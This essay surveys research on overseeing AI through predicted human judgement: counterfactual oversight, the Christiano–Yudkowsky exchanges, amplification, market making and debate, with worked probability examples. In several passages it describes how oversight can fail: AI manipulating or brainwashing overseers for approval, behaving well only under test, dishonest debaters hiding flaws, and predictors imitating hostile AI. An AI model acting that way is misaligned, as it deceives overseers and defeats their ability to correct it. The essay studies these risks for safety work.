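Each time the system needs feedback, it randomly decides whether to consult the overseer, with a small probability of doing so, such as 0.001%. If it consults her, it sends her the decision and its context, and she can take hours or days to answer. Whether or not it consults her, the system predicts the answer she would eventually give if consulted and acts on that prediction immediately. Her real answers provide data for later predictions.

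At this rate, a system that makes ten million decisions a day would send its overseer about 100 of them. The foundation, with 2,000 drafts a month, would consult its overseer about once every four years. A probability of 2.5% would suit the foundation better, because it would send her the 50 drafts a month she has time to read.

The predictor must not be able to tell how the coin will land. Its task is then an ordinary conditional prediction of what the overseer will say if someone asks her. The consulted cases are also a random sample of all cases, so they can be used to test the predictor.

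Christiano gives two reasons for not reducing the probability that the overseer steps in to zero. First, an overseer who steps in once a century may forget what she is supposed to do, though one person could stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day from a warehouse of thousands of machines. Second, the predictor needs data, although a sophisticated one might need little. For example, someone who hears the overseer say "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that she would object to a plan that involves dropping them.

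If the predictor is very good, this arrangement may be better than having a person approve every action, because she can think longer about the few decisions she sees. Any failure would then come either from the predictor or from a mistake she would have made herself. Christiano adds that even a weak predictor separates human judgement from human preferences. The system might miss problems that a person would catch, but its failures wouldn't come from having different goals from that person.

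That is hard to accept when the predictor's errors are foreseeable. If the foundation's predictor always underrates arts proposals, the system will treat arts applicants just as it would if the overseer disliked the arts, even though it has no preference of its own against them. The separation works best when the predictor's errors are unrelated to anything people care about, and efficiency nearly guarantees this, at least for the things the reference observer can recognise.

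For particular applications, Christiano proposes a test in which developers would record the context of a decision, have people deliberate about it at length, and compare how well an AI and a person under normal time pressure predicted the outcome of that deliberation. He thinks the objection to automating the decision would be substantially weaker if the AI predicted better. He is willing to apply this reasoning even to the human rights objections to autonomous weapons, though he warns that such weapons might make killing cheaper and less risky for those who do it.

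### Must the predictor be superhuman?

Christiano concedes that nobody can guarantee good enough predictors for every system people build. But he says the predictors "never need to exercise superhuman ability" and concludes that good enough ones will certainly exist by the time AI is broadly at human level.

The case for using a predicted overseer is that the real overseer is human, so a system with all her abilities could read the same proposal, follow the same steps and reach a similar verdict. This holds even if the AI being overseen is much more capable than any person, because the predictor only has to work out what she would say about that AI's plan, which is easier than working out whether the plan is good.

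A system can be as capable as a person and still predict her judgements poorly. Two equally good reviewers often disagree about a grant proposal, and each would sometimes mispredict the other. To predict one of them well, a system needs to know about her tastes, experience and blind spots. Some of this may not be recorded anywhere.

Speed is another difficulty. Christiano claims that counterfactual oversight lets a system act in seconds on a conclusion that would take a person hours to reach. A predictor with only human ability couldn't follow every step of the person's reasoning in that time. The predictor would need to think much faster than a person or find shortcuts, which might fail on unfamiliar cases.

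Whether the claim is true also depends on how good the predictor must be. If a competent colleague would be an acceptable stand-in for the overseer, a predictor with human ability is enough. A predictor that is efficient relative to everyone would need a superhuman ability, even if a narrow one. AI systems may also reach human level in other skills before they reach it in predicting human judgement. Christiano allows for this in a discussion beneath Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, where he writes that people are still needed wherever they have abilities that early AI lacks, "especially for reasoning about other humans".

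### Yudkowsky's burrito

That discussion began with task-directed AI, which Yudkowsky thought might be comparatively safe to build. Such an AI, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *genie*, carries out limited orders and can check with its user before and during a task. It differs from a *sovereign*, which pursues long-term goals on its own.

Christiano thought that consulting people so often would put the genie at a serious disadvantage. Those people would need AI help to decide, and the AIs helping them would need to consult people too. For example, if each decision required ten smaller consultations, each of those required ten more, and so on, there would be 100 consultations at the second level and 1,000 at the third. A system that predicted the user's instructions would avoid these consultations. As far as Christiano could see, the genie's only advantage over such a system was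 that it made no prediction errors about people.

Yudkowsky replied that this was exactly the advantage he had in mind. In his example, a cautious genie asked for a burrito only needs to make it with few side effects and report any large ones it expects, so that the user can check them. It doesn't need to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. He thought this would plausibly be much easier than learning to predict everything people care about. He also expected some kinds of human reaction to be far harder to learn than others. This is his objection about *coverage*, that a model may predict most of a person's reactions well and still miss an important class of them.

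Christiano replied that predictors would make mistakes, but that the resulting failures "don't look malignant". The catastrophe both men feared was an AI intelligently pursuing goals alien to people. A system that mispredicts its user might do something she doesn't quite want for a while, as might a system that makes any other kind of mistake. The worst errors should be easy to avoid, because a predictor doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that users will rarely give instructions that would lead to their own deaths. He also suggested training a classifier to detect any instruction with even a 1% chance of drawing a vigorous objection from the user. He thought it would catch most of the instructions she really would object to, provided that nothing was searching for plans to get past it.

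Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky thought such a system would predict instructions that led to the user's death. Yudkowsky said yes. He added that Christiano hadn't shown that every fatal outcome with more advanced systems would involve a prediction error, since a user might approve a fatal plan by mistake.

He also argued that a superhumanly capable system could still need people, because they might have better settings on what he called reflectively consistent degrees of freedom. These are matters on which an agent can reflect indefinitely, find nothing wrong with its own position and still differ from people. Examples include basic values and a reluctance to give in to blackmail.

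### The weak claim and the strong claim

To make the disagreement more precise, Christiano described a way to convert any genie that is safe with human involvement into a *pseudo-genie*. Whenever the original would consult a person, the pseudo-genie consults her with a small probability. Otherwise it predicts her response and behaves as if she had given it. This is counterfactual oversight again, applied to a system that is already safe. He then made two claims, which Yudkowsky (2015) quotes in his reply:

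- **The weak claim:** the pseudo-genie will not fail catastrophically unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would also fail catastrophically.
- **The strong claim:** if the human behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie will not fail catastrophically unless it makes a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong or the original genie would also fail catastrophically.

The weak claim is nearly true by logic alone, because if every prediction matches what the person would have said, the pseudo-genie will do whatever the genie would have done. But it provides little reassurance, because every predictor is sometimes inaccurate, as Christiano acknowledged. The strong claim would be much more useful because it allows ordinary mistakes and requires only that the predictor avoid glaring ones, which seems like something developers could achieve and check.

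Yudkowsky accepted the weak claim with some conditions. One is that people must respond the same way whether or not they remember the earlier steps. A user who has answered 99 questions about a project may react to the hundredth differently from one who sees only the hundredth. The conversion must also not create new pressure on the system to manipulate its user. He set aside the possibility that a very detailed prediction of a person would itself be a conscious mind that could suffer, which he calls *mindcrime*. His main doubt was whether the predictions would be accurate. He expected most attempts to convert a useful genie to fail because the genie couldn't reliably predict people at the most critical moments.

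### Ten barrels

Yudkowsky objects to the phrase "obviously and badly wrong" in the strong claim. He imagines ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth contains white balls, but the AI predicts "red". The person is appalled, because red is nothing like white.

The error is obvious and large to her, but the AI reasoned well from the data it had. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such cases, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees nine reds in a row should give the next barrel a 10/11 chance (about 91%) of being red.

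The barrels represent the reflectively consistent degrees of freedom. Knowing a person's views on some of them doesn't settle her views on the others. Suppose the foundation's overseer has approved nine medical trials in which the volunteers could expect to benefit, and the next trial pays healthy people to accept a serious risk. It may be obvious to her that the foundation shouldn't fund this trial, but her nine earlier verdicts may give no indication why.

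The predictor may be efficient relative to an observer who has only its data, but not relative to anyone who can look into the barrel. The strong claim requires it to be efficient relative to the people who can look. Yudkowsky made much the same distinction without using the term "efficiency". He accepted that a genie could be converted if the predictions were "really actually accurate", not merely reasonable given past data. He concluded that people should be kept in the loop because of the gap between the two.

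A system that accurately estimates its own uncertainty could narrow the gap. If it gives the tenth barrel only a 91% chance of being red, and must consult the person about high-stakes decisions whenever it is less than 99.9% confident, it will consult her before acting. Christiano's advice to consult the real overseer about high-stakes decisions has the same effect. The coin alone does not, because with a 0.001% chance of heads, it will almost certainly not come up heads for the tenth barrel. The predictor could still be far too confident if it doesn't recognise the tenth barrel as a new kind of case.

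### One objection in 100 rounds

Yudkowsky thought it more worrying in practice that many small divergences could add up to a catastrophe. He began with a genie that relies on its user to perform ten different checks. For any single check, it may be reasonable to predict that she will miss the problem, even though she would normally catch it on at least one of the ten. If she had an independent 60% chance of missing it on each check, she would miss it on all ten only 0.6% of the time, but a predictor that always chose the more likely outcome would predict that she misses it every time. He thought this exact case unlikely because people's lapses tend to be correlated, so if the predictor expected her to miss a problem on all ten checks, she probably would.

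In his more plausible version, the user would say something important in at least one round out of 100. The most reasonable single prediction for any given round is that she won't say it, but if she doesn't say it in any of the 100 rounds, the result is catastrophic.

Suppose she has a 1% chance of objecting in each round, and the rounds are independent. The chance that she doesn't object in 100 rounds is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.366, so the chance of at least one objection is

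$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.634.$$

A system that always predicts her likeliest reaction will be right in 99% of rounds and never predict an objection. The result changes if the system instead draws a reaction at random according to its estimated probabilities:

| Source of each reaction | Chance of at least one objection in 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| The real overseer, who objects 1% of the time | 63.4% |
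| A system that always predicts the likeliest reaction | 0% |
| A system that draws reactions at random, with a 1% chance of an objection | 63.4% |
| A system that draws reactions at random, with a 0.5% chance of an objection | 39.4% |

So the failure can occur even when the underlying predictor is efficient. A predictor that reports a 1% chance of an objection in every round is exactly right, and nobody could improve on it without more information. The error occurs when the system treats "1%" as "no objection" and proceeds as if the overseer had said so. Drawing at random avoids this, but it is sensitive to small errors in the prediction. Underestimating the chance of an objection by half a percentage point would be hard to notice in any one round, but over 100 rounds it would remove more than a third of the protection that the real overseer would have given.

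With Christiano's proposed classifier, a system that paused whenever the chance of an objection was at least 1% would pause in all 100 rounds, and the overseer would have no objection in about 99 of them. This is safe but takes up a lot of her time, and the design was meant to consult her less often.

Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that the rounds are not independent. If the overseer nearly always speaks up within 100 rounds and has said nothing in 99, she is very likely to speak in the last one, and a system that still predicts silence is making a large and obvious error. Yudkowsky granted the point but thought that a system with incomplete coverage of human reactions might make this error. There might also be a gradual decline over a million simulated rounds, with no final round.

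Over a million independent rounds, the real overseer would object about 10,000 times. Counterfactual oversight that consulted her in 0.001% of rounds would reach her only about ten times. The chance that she would object at least once in those ten rounds is under 10%, so the people in charge might never hear an objection.

### Efficient relative to whom?

Christiano's remark that mispredictions don't look malignant answers part of Yudkowsky's concern, though it came before the barrel example. A predictor that wrongly answers "red" for the tenth barrel hasn't acquired an alien goal, and people who see the mistake can correct it. But this reassurance depends on people seeing the mistake in time and on no single mistake doing irreversible harm. The slow decline over many rounds need not involve malice either, and it is dangerous because no round looks bad enough to make anyone stop.

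Another answer is to start by assuming efficiency relative to an average graduate, which the commenter on Yudkowsky's article about efficiency was willing to do. Arbital doesn't name the commenter, but the comment is probably Christiano's, since it addresses Yudkowsky, refers to "our disagreements about safety" and fits Christiano's position. The commenter traces many of those disagreements to this assumption, and adds that assuming an AI is smarter than people in every way only makes the safety problem easier.

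This is a reasonable first assumption because it lets researchers ask what would still go wrong with a competent predictor. But it takes for granted much of what Yudkowsky doubted. If the graduate can look into the tenth barrel, a predictor that is efficient relative to him will not confidently call it red. If he knows that the overseer objects in about one round in 100, the predictor must also report that 1% chance. Much of the original dispute is about whether developers can build such a predictor.

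In a related exchange on Arbital, an anonymous commenter defending Christiano's approach called this an empirical question. The commenter argued that if an AI can learn that people dislike large side effects, researchers needn't solve that problem by hand, and that learning has usually done better than hand-written rules. Yudkowsky replied that he would be nervous about whether anyone could settle the question in time. Optimists could say that more predictive power would fix any bad errors simple systems made, while pessimists could dismiss perfect learning on the grounds that the test problems were too similar to the training problems. Neither result would show how the system behaves in the situation where a failure would be fatal. He was willing to see researchers try both approaches in parallel.

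### When something else supplies the verdict

Christiano deliberately set aside the possibility that a predictor might come to expect something other than the overseer to write the verdicts it predicts. A predictor learns from recorded verdicts and tries to predict what the next record will contain. Normally this amounts to predicting the overseer, because she writes the record. In the discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano said the main new catastrophic risk he could see in his approach was an agent that thinks it is in a simulation. Such an agent might believe that a hostile superintelligence was running the simulation and was about to take the human's place. It could then make predictions that seem obviously and badly wrong to everyone else. Christiano said that for this reason even the strong claim was far from perfect reassurance.

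Let $q$ be the probability the predictor gives to another source of the verdict. Its estimate of the chance of approval is then

$$p=(1-q)\,p_{\text{human}}+q\,p_{\text{other}}.$$

Suppose the overseer would approve a reckless plan with probability 1%, and the other source would certainly approve it. If $q$ is 0.6, the predicted probability of approval is $0.4\times0.01+0.6\times1=0.604$. The system would act as if the overseer would probably approve, even though it puts her own probability of approval at 1%.

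If $q$ were equally high for all decisions, developers would quickly find the error through ordinary checks, because the predictions wouldn't match her verdicts. The error is harder to find if the predictor assigns a high probability to interference only in major decisions, on the grounds that nobody would bother to fake a verdict on a small grant. The predictor could then be accurate on every routine case that developers check.

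The problem can also arise without a simulation. If the foundation's overseer starts letting a chatbot write her verdicts, a predictor trained on the records will gradually learn to predict the chatbot. Its predictions may be very accurate but no longer reflect what she thinks.

Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues examined the general problem in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which treats language models as predictors of the text they would encounter in the world. They warn that such a model may predict the output of another AI without its users realising. For example, if someone asks for a brilliant research paper from several decades ahead, the model may predict that an AI probably wrote it and imitate that AI, including any harmful aims it predicts the AI would have. Their main remedy is to choose the conditions of the prediction so that a human is the most likely author.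 They are fairly optimistic about using predictors this way for abilities up to or slightly beyond the human level, but less so for tasks far beyond what people could do.

This matters for predictions of considered judgement, because an overseer with unlimited help will probably get some of it from AI. The more help developers ask the predictor to imagine, the more plausible it becomes that an AI has shaped the verdict. Christiano had a similar worry about long reflection, which might change a person's priorities or even convince her that she is in a simulation. He therefore preferred to predict what she would say after a few hours at her desk under completely normal conditions.

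### An imagined overseer

Steven Byrnes (2026) returned to Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents a decade later, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's proposed method for training such agents. Byrnes doesn't think it would produce very powerful AI, but he wanted to see whether approval-directed agents were worth keeping without it.

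He takes up an argument the researcher Abram Demski made in 2018. An AI that tries to maximise a person's future rating has a reason to deceive or brainwash her, since a brainwashed person will give high ratings. An approval-directed agent has the *current* person evaluate its plans instead. She hasn't been brainwashed, so she gives the plan to brainwash her a low rating, and the agent doesn't carry it out.

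In practice, a learned substitute for the overseer would have to evaluate the AI's plans. Byrnes notes that even a person going about their day considers several plans per second, so useful AI systems would need billions or trillions of evaluations. He asks what happens when the substitute's judgements differ from the real overseer's. He also points out that the substitute would lack whatever knowledge the overseer lacks. If an AI were inventing an exotic technology, the overseer wouldn't understand most of its ideas, so accurately predicting her opinion wouldn't help the AI choose between them.

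Byrnes thinks human pride works in a similar way. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval but wouldn't want to win it by pretending to be honest. The trick might well impress Hugh later, but when Alex considers it, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a generally intelligent mind can evaluate its plans partly by imagined approval, and that this can discourage manipulation.

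The analogy is little help in judging accuracy, though. Byrnes observes that only Alex's beliefs about Hugh matter, and that the admired person could be dead or fictional. A commenter on his essay objects that if imagined approval diverges from what is good, no feedback will correct it. An AI whose imagined overseer disapproves of deception might be safer than one without such an overseer, but it could still be badly wrong about what the real overseer wants. Byrnes doesn't claim to have solved this, and says he doesn't know whether the idea leads to safe AI.

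### Replacing a committee

The same dispute came up again in a December 2024 post on human-AI complementarity by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They argued that people would probably always have to help confirm that AI systems follow human values. They thought AI might become good at predicting what people want in unfamiliar situations, but that in completely new situations it probably couldn't do this without consulting people.

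A commenter disagreed, arguing that a committee of people reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system that a sufficiently capable AI can predict like any other. Before an important decision, the AI could predict what the committee would conclude and treat the prediction as feedback. If the prediction was accurate, the committee wouldn't need to meet. He thought this might even be safer, because the AI might have less opportunity to interfere with a prediction built into its own decision-making than to manipulate real people.

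He also doubted that a committee's conclusions were the right target. People give different answers depending on how someone frames the question or what they have recently read, and he saw no neutral setting in which their answers would be correct. He wanted AI to learn an account of human values that allows for this inconsistency.

Sophie Bridgers, replying for the team, asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. She answered that people would have to evaluate what the AI had learned. If it did well, they could contribute less, but they would have to keep checking because their values would change and the system might drift. She also warned that an AI aware of its situation might behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

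The commenter is right that if a prediction is accurate, holding the meeting adds nothing to that decision. But the foundation can't establish that the predictions are accurate without holding some of the meetings. It could cancel most of them once the predictor had a good record. That record would be weak evidence for a decision unlike any the committee has considered before, so the committee would then have a good reason to meet.

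## Why do amplification and debate need an efficient predictor?

Some proposals use predicted judgements to make further judgements. To judge a long draft, the foundation's overseer might ask a model twenty smaller questions, and the model would answer each one by predicting what she would conclude if she investigated. Its mistakes would then affect her verdict, and also the next model if developers trained it on that verdict.

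Christiano described an idealised version of this arrangement in *Implementing our considered judgment*. He asked how someone with a very powerful prediction algorithm could use it to build a machine that does what they want.

### When consulting the oracle changes nothing

Suppose the overseer has a few days to answer a question $Q$. She can write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. She can also ask a function $J$ any question and get an immediate answer. Let $R(Q,J)$ be her final answer. Christiano regards $R$ as an improved version of $J$, because the overseer has access to all of $J$'s answers and several days to improve on them.

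Now suppose that her answer always turns out to be the one $J$ would have given in the first place:

$$J(Q)=R(Q,J)\quad\text{for every question } Q.$$

A function with this property is a *fixed point*. Christiano says it reflects her considered judgement. More reflection would not change her views. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such function exists, provided that $J$ may choose some of its answers at random.

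For example, she can decide whether White can win from some chess position by asking $J$ about every position that White could move to. She can recognise a checkmate herself, and if $J$ is right about all of those positions, she will be right about this one. So her considered judgement about chess could be perfect even if she plays badly. She could also find the best plan for a moon landing by dividing all possible plans into two groups, asking $J$ for the best plan in each and comparing the two.

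Christiano also gives reasons to distrust the definition. A four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, because the child wouldn't know what to ask. Adults may have crossed some threshold that the child hasn't, but this is only a hope. A fixed point can also be bad. If she forgets that a chess game can loop, $J$ could give any verdict on the positions in the loop, and the verdicts would support each other. In an extreme case, the answer to every question might be a text that persuades its reader to give the same text as her own answer. Christiano thinks she could prevent such failures by checking her reasoning in enormous detail. He compares this to computing on unreliable hardware, where checking helps only if it removes errors faster than it introduces them.

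### Training on the wrong questions

To approximate $J$, Christiano assumes an algorithm called Predict() that predicts the next observation in a sequence. The program keeps a log of past questions, each followed by the overseer's answer. To compute $J(Q)$, it appends $Q$ to a copy of the log and runs Predict() on it to predict the next entry.

For 99% of the questions it receives, the program does only this. For the other 1%, it also generates a random practice question. The overseer spends a few days on the practice question, consulting $J$ whenever she likes, and the program adds the question and her answer to the log. Each consultation takes one more call to Predict(), so she never has to wait for anyone else to deliberate. If Predict() makes no mistakes, $J(Q)$ is the answer she would give with $J$'s help, which is the definition of her considered judgement.

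The scheme breaks down once Predict() makes a few mistakes. A random computer file, used as a question, is almost certain to be gibberish. Suppose that only one in 100,000 makes sense. Predict() could then be right about 99.999% of the practice questions and wrong about every question that anyone wants to ask. It would still nearly satisfy the condition for epistemic efficiency, because a correction that applied only to meaningful questions would affect one case in 100,000 and so have a tiny average effect.

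The overseer might also answer differently from usual if 100,000 coin flips happened to spell out a sensible question about scientific method, because she would suspect that something strange was going on.

Christiano fixes this by having Predict() write the practice questions. Each log entry now starts with a 0 if it contains a question and its answer, or a 1 if it contains only a question of the kind that $J$ receives. To create a practice question, the program writes a 1 and takes whatever question Predict() predicts will come next. The overseer answers it with $J$'s help. The program then picks at random one of the questions that $J$ has just received, either the user's original question or one that the overseer asked while working. It logs the practice question and her answer with probability one half, and otherwise logs the question it picked.

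Predict() therefore learns from the log what people ask as well as how the overseer answers. Once it has learned what people ask, the practice questions come from the same distribution as the real ones, so good average performance on the practice questions implies good average performance in use. But a good average doesn't guarantee a good answer to every question. As with the tenth barrel, random sampling will hardly ever show the overseer a rare question on which lives depend.

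### Iterated distillation and amplification

Nobody has an algorithm as good as Predict(). Christiano's more practical proposal, *iterated distillation and amplification* (IDA), uses ordinary machine learning and builds up from easy questions. *Amplification* lets a person answer harder questions by calling an AI system many times. *Distillation* trains a fast model to predict the answers of a slower process, such as an amplified human.

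The researcher Beth Barnes describes the steps of amplification in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then tackles a larger problem by handing parts of it to copies of that model, and developers train a new model to imitate the person and her helpers as a team. She can then use the new model as a helper for still larger problems. After many rounds, the latest model should give the answers that an enormous hierarchy of people would give if each could delegate questions to others below.

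At the foundation, the first model might learn to check single lines of a budget. The overseer could then check a whole budget by calling that model fifty times, and developers could train a second model to predict the result in one step. The overseer could use the second model, along with others for statistics and ethics, to judge entire drafts. In Christiano's terms, developers start each round with some $J$, work out $R(Q,J)$ for many questions, and train a new $J$ to predict the results. If all goes well, $J$ gets closer to a fixed point.

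Each distillation step predicts the overseer's judgement, so foreseeable errors matter here as they do for any predictor, and they also pass to later models. Suppose the budget model always misses errors in exchange rates. The overseer relies on it, so she will miss them too when she judges drafts, and the next model will learn her verdicts as correct answers. That model could predict its target perfectly and still approve drafts that she would reject if she checked the exchange rates herself. Showing that a model predicts the amplified overseer efficiently is therefore not enough. Someone also has to compare its verdicts with those of a person who has better help than the previous models provided.

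### A hundred sub-answers

Even an efficient predictor may be too unreliable for amplification, because errors accumulate. Suppose each of the overseer's conclusions rests on 100 sub-answers, and each sub-answer independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 100 are right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so about 63% of her conclusions rest on at least one error. The predictor would still be efficient by any standard if nobody could have said which sub-answers were wrong.

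An obvious remedy is to ask three copies of the model and take the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies are, which has probability

$$3\times0.01^2\times0.99+0.01^3\approx0.0003,$$

or about 0.03%. The remedy works much less well if the copies tend to be wrong about the same questions.

| How three copies err, each about 1% of the time | Error rate of the majority | Chance that 100 majority answers are all right |
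|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.03% | 97% |
| Half of each copy's errors shared by all three | 0.5% | 60% |
| All errors shared | 1% | 37% |

Copies of a single model have had the same training, so they probably share many errors. Research on *debate*, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, provides some evidence of this. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), combining several AI judges did not improve overall performance. On panels of identical models, wrong positions seemed to be at least as persuasive as right ones. Groups of people did benefit from pooling their verdicts, most of all when the researchers weighted each vote by the voter's confidence.

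Efficiency rules out shared errors that the reference observer could foresee, such as every copy being too generous to budgets in foreign currencies. It permits errors without a pattern, which voting among independent copies can reduce. It also permits shared errors that the observer could not foresee, such as missing a subtle statistical fallacy, and voting cannot reduce those.

Efficient predictions for single answers also don't establish how often errors occur together. The 37% figure assumes that errors are independent. If the 100 sub-answers were always either all right or all wrong, the chance of no errors would be 99%. If exactly one sub-answer, chosen at random each time, were wrong, the chance would be zero. Each answer has a 99% chance of being right in all three cases, so a predictor would have to estimate the probabilities of combinations of answers to tell the cases apart.

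### Betting on the judge

Christiano has also proposed that experts bet on a judge's verdict. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a claim, and Judy, the judge, doesn't have time to hear every argument. She asks them to bet on what she would conclude if she heard all the arguments. If one of them won't bet at even odds, she can treat the matter as settled without listening to either.

If both experts are confident, Judy can make money from their disagreement. Suppose each thinks they have a two-in-three chance of convincing her and will risk \$2 to win \$1. She takes both bets. Whoever wins, she collects \$2 from the loser and pays \$1 to the winner. She raises the stakes until either the experts' odds nearly agree or the profit is large enough to pay for the time needed to hear their arguments. If the odds agree, she can use them as the probability that she would accept the claim.

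Alice and Bob can also bet on the smaller claims within their arguments, and on the claims within those. Christiano suggests replacing dollars with minutes of Judy's attention. With 100 similar claims, he would limit the stake on each to about a tenth of the total pool, so that luck doesn't matter too much. If the pool is 60 minutes, the experts could back 100 claims with six minutes each. The stakes would add up to 600 minutes of potential hearings, most of which would never take place.

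The scheme lets a person gain by correcting a bad prediction, which an ordinary reward model does not. When the odds settle, neither Alice nor Bob sees a profitable bet, so the odds should be roughly efficient relative to both of them. But any mistake they both make will remain in the odds. Christiano also notes that at small stakes people may accept bad odds just for the chance to persuade Judy. And the odds predict what Judy would believe, which may be false.

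### Arguing until the prediction stops moving

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) applies a similar idea to training, using a human and two models, a predictor and an adversary. The predictor estimates what the human will think about a question at the end of the procedure. The adversary then writes an argument intended to move the human's opinion as far as possible from that estimate. The predictor updates its estimate to account for the argument, the adversary tries again, and they continue until the estimates stop changing. Developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

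Hubinger draws an analogy to a trader who can influence the event a market is predicting. If shares that pay \$1 when the event happens cost 40 cents, and the trader can raise the event's probability to 90%, buying shares is very profitable. A stable price therefore suggests that nobody can move the probability much. Similarly, a stable prediction of someone's opinion suggests that no further argument would change that opinion. Hubinger calls the result a sort of reflective equilibrium, and it resembles Christiano's fixed point.

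The stopping rule also resembles efficiency relative to the adversary, but it is more demanding because this adversary can cause the predictor's errors by changing the human's mind, while Yudkowsky's observer only has to foresee them. How much the rule guarantees depends on the adversary's skill, because the predictions will stop changing too early if the adversary overlooks an argument that would have changed the human's mind.

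For this to work, the adversary must also optimize only for the reward from its next argument. An adversary that planned ahead could release its information in tiny pieces and collect a reward for each. Christiano rejected an earlier proposal by the researcher Katja Grace for this reason, but Hubinger thinks developers should want this short-sightedness anyway and could check for it.

A commenter on Hubinger's post doubted that the predictions would converge to the truth, or converge at all. Suppose the question is the sum of 100 numbers, and the true answer is about 1,000. The adversary could claim to have picked two numbers at random, 20 and 30, and conclude that the sum is probably 2,500. If this claim sways the human even slightly, the adversary has a reason to make it. Hubinger replied that the adversary would have no lasting reason to make the claim if a further argument would change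 the human's mind back. The commenter thought this would work only if the transcript was long enough to include all the necessary arguments.

Hubinger suggested shortening the transcript by letting the human rely on the predictor's answers about smaller sums. The commenter replied that this could be circular. The predictor might support the wrong answer "8 − 5 = 2" by citing 2 + 5 = 8, and support that by citing the subtraction. This is the same problem as in the looping chess game, and it disappears only if every question breaks down into simpler ones. That is easy to arrange in arithmetic but much harder for most of what an overseer has to judge.

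*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts Hubinger's market making proposal to groups of language models that buy and sell claims. To support the original proposal, an experiment would need to show that its predictor anticipates people's conclusions better than an ordinary language model does. Hubinger reported no such experiment.

### Debate and arguments with hidden flaws

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety by debate in 2018. In the recursive version, one AI breaks its claim into smaller claims, its opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach something a person can easily judge. The foundation's overseer might only have to decide whether one spreadsheet cell matches an invoice, without ever reading a 200-page draft.

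In theory, debate uses very little human time. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), for any problem debate can decide, the number of points in the transcript that the judge must look at grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. In the experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate significantly improved human judges' accuracy, while advice from a single AI made people more confident but not more accurate. Results for weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvements to declines. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues in which debate did best of four oversight games, though success rates in all four fell as the overseen system became stronger.

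The theoretical results originally assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw in a false argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

A simple example involves RSA-2048, a very large number known to be the product of two primes that nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, she would have to make progress on a factoring problem that is thought to be intractable. If the debaters then divide the range into smaller intervals, almost every interval will contain no factor,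 so almost every spot check will favour the dishonest debater.

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for the dishonest debater, who picks a relevant claim that would be true if their answer were correct and otherwise has about a 50% chance of being true. The debater uses the claim to support their answer, then repeats the process. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is less than one in 1,000, so the debater can assume that at least one is false without knowing which.

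An honest argument can look much like a dishonest one, because it may also be long and a single mistake can ruin it. The most accurate thing either debater can say about each step may be that it has a small chance of being wrong. Those estimates could be efficient relative to both debaters and the judge, and the judge still couldn't tell from them whether the conclusion is true. Barnes and Christiano believe this problem may limit IDA as well as debate. They conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believe many important decisions aren't supported by either kind of argument.

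### The prover and the estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which Alice, the prover, answers a question and breaks her answer into subclaims. Her opponent Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to the subclaims and to combinations of them, and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and at the end a human checks Bob's last estimate.

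Alice's reward in each round is, up to a scaling factor,

$$A\,(Y-p),$$

where $p$ is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and $A$ is +1 if she calls it too low, −1 if she calls it too high and 0 if she accepts it. In the last round, $Y$ is the human verdict. In earlier rounds, a trusted random process draws true-or-false values for the subclaims from Bob's new probabilities, and $Y$ is what they imply about the claim. This checks whether his new estimates are consistent with his old one.

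Suppose Bob gives a final claim a 30% chance of being true and Alice says this is too low. She gains 0.70 if the human finds it true and loses 0.30 otherwise. If 30% is accurate, her expected reward is $0.3\times0.7-0.7\times0.3=0$. If the real chance is 50%, her expected reward is 0.20. She can expect a positive reward only if she can predict the direction of Bob's error.

Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false and specifies that exactly one is. Alice can't profit from his estimates on average, and they correctly imply that her argument fails. Bob needs to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims, because if he treated the ten as independent, he would give the argument a $0.9^{10}\approx35\%$ chance of being sound.

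However, a dishonest Bob could say the same thing about an honest argument whose ten subclaims are all true. Each of his probabilities would be off by only 0.1, and an honest Alice could collect only a small reward for pointing this out. The guarantee therefore requires *stability*. An argument is $\rho$-stable if changing each sub-answer with probability at most $\varepsilon$ changes the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. An argument that needs all ten subclaims to be true has $\rho=10$.

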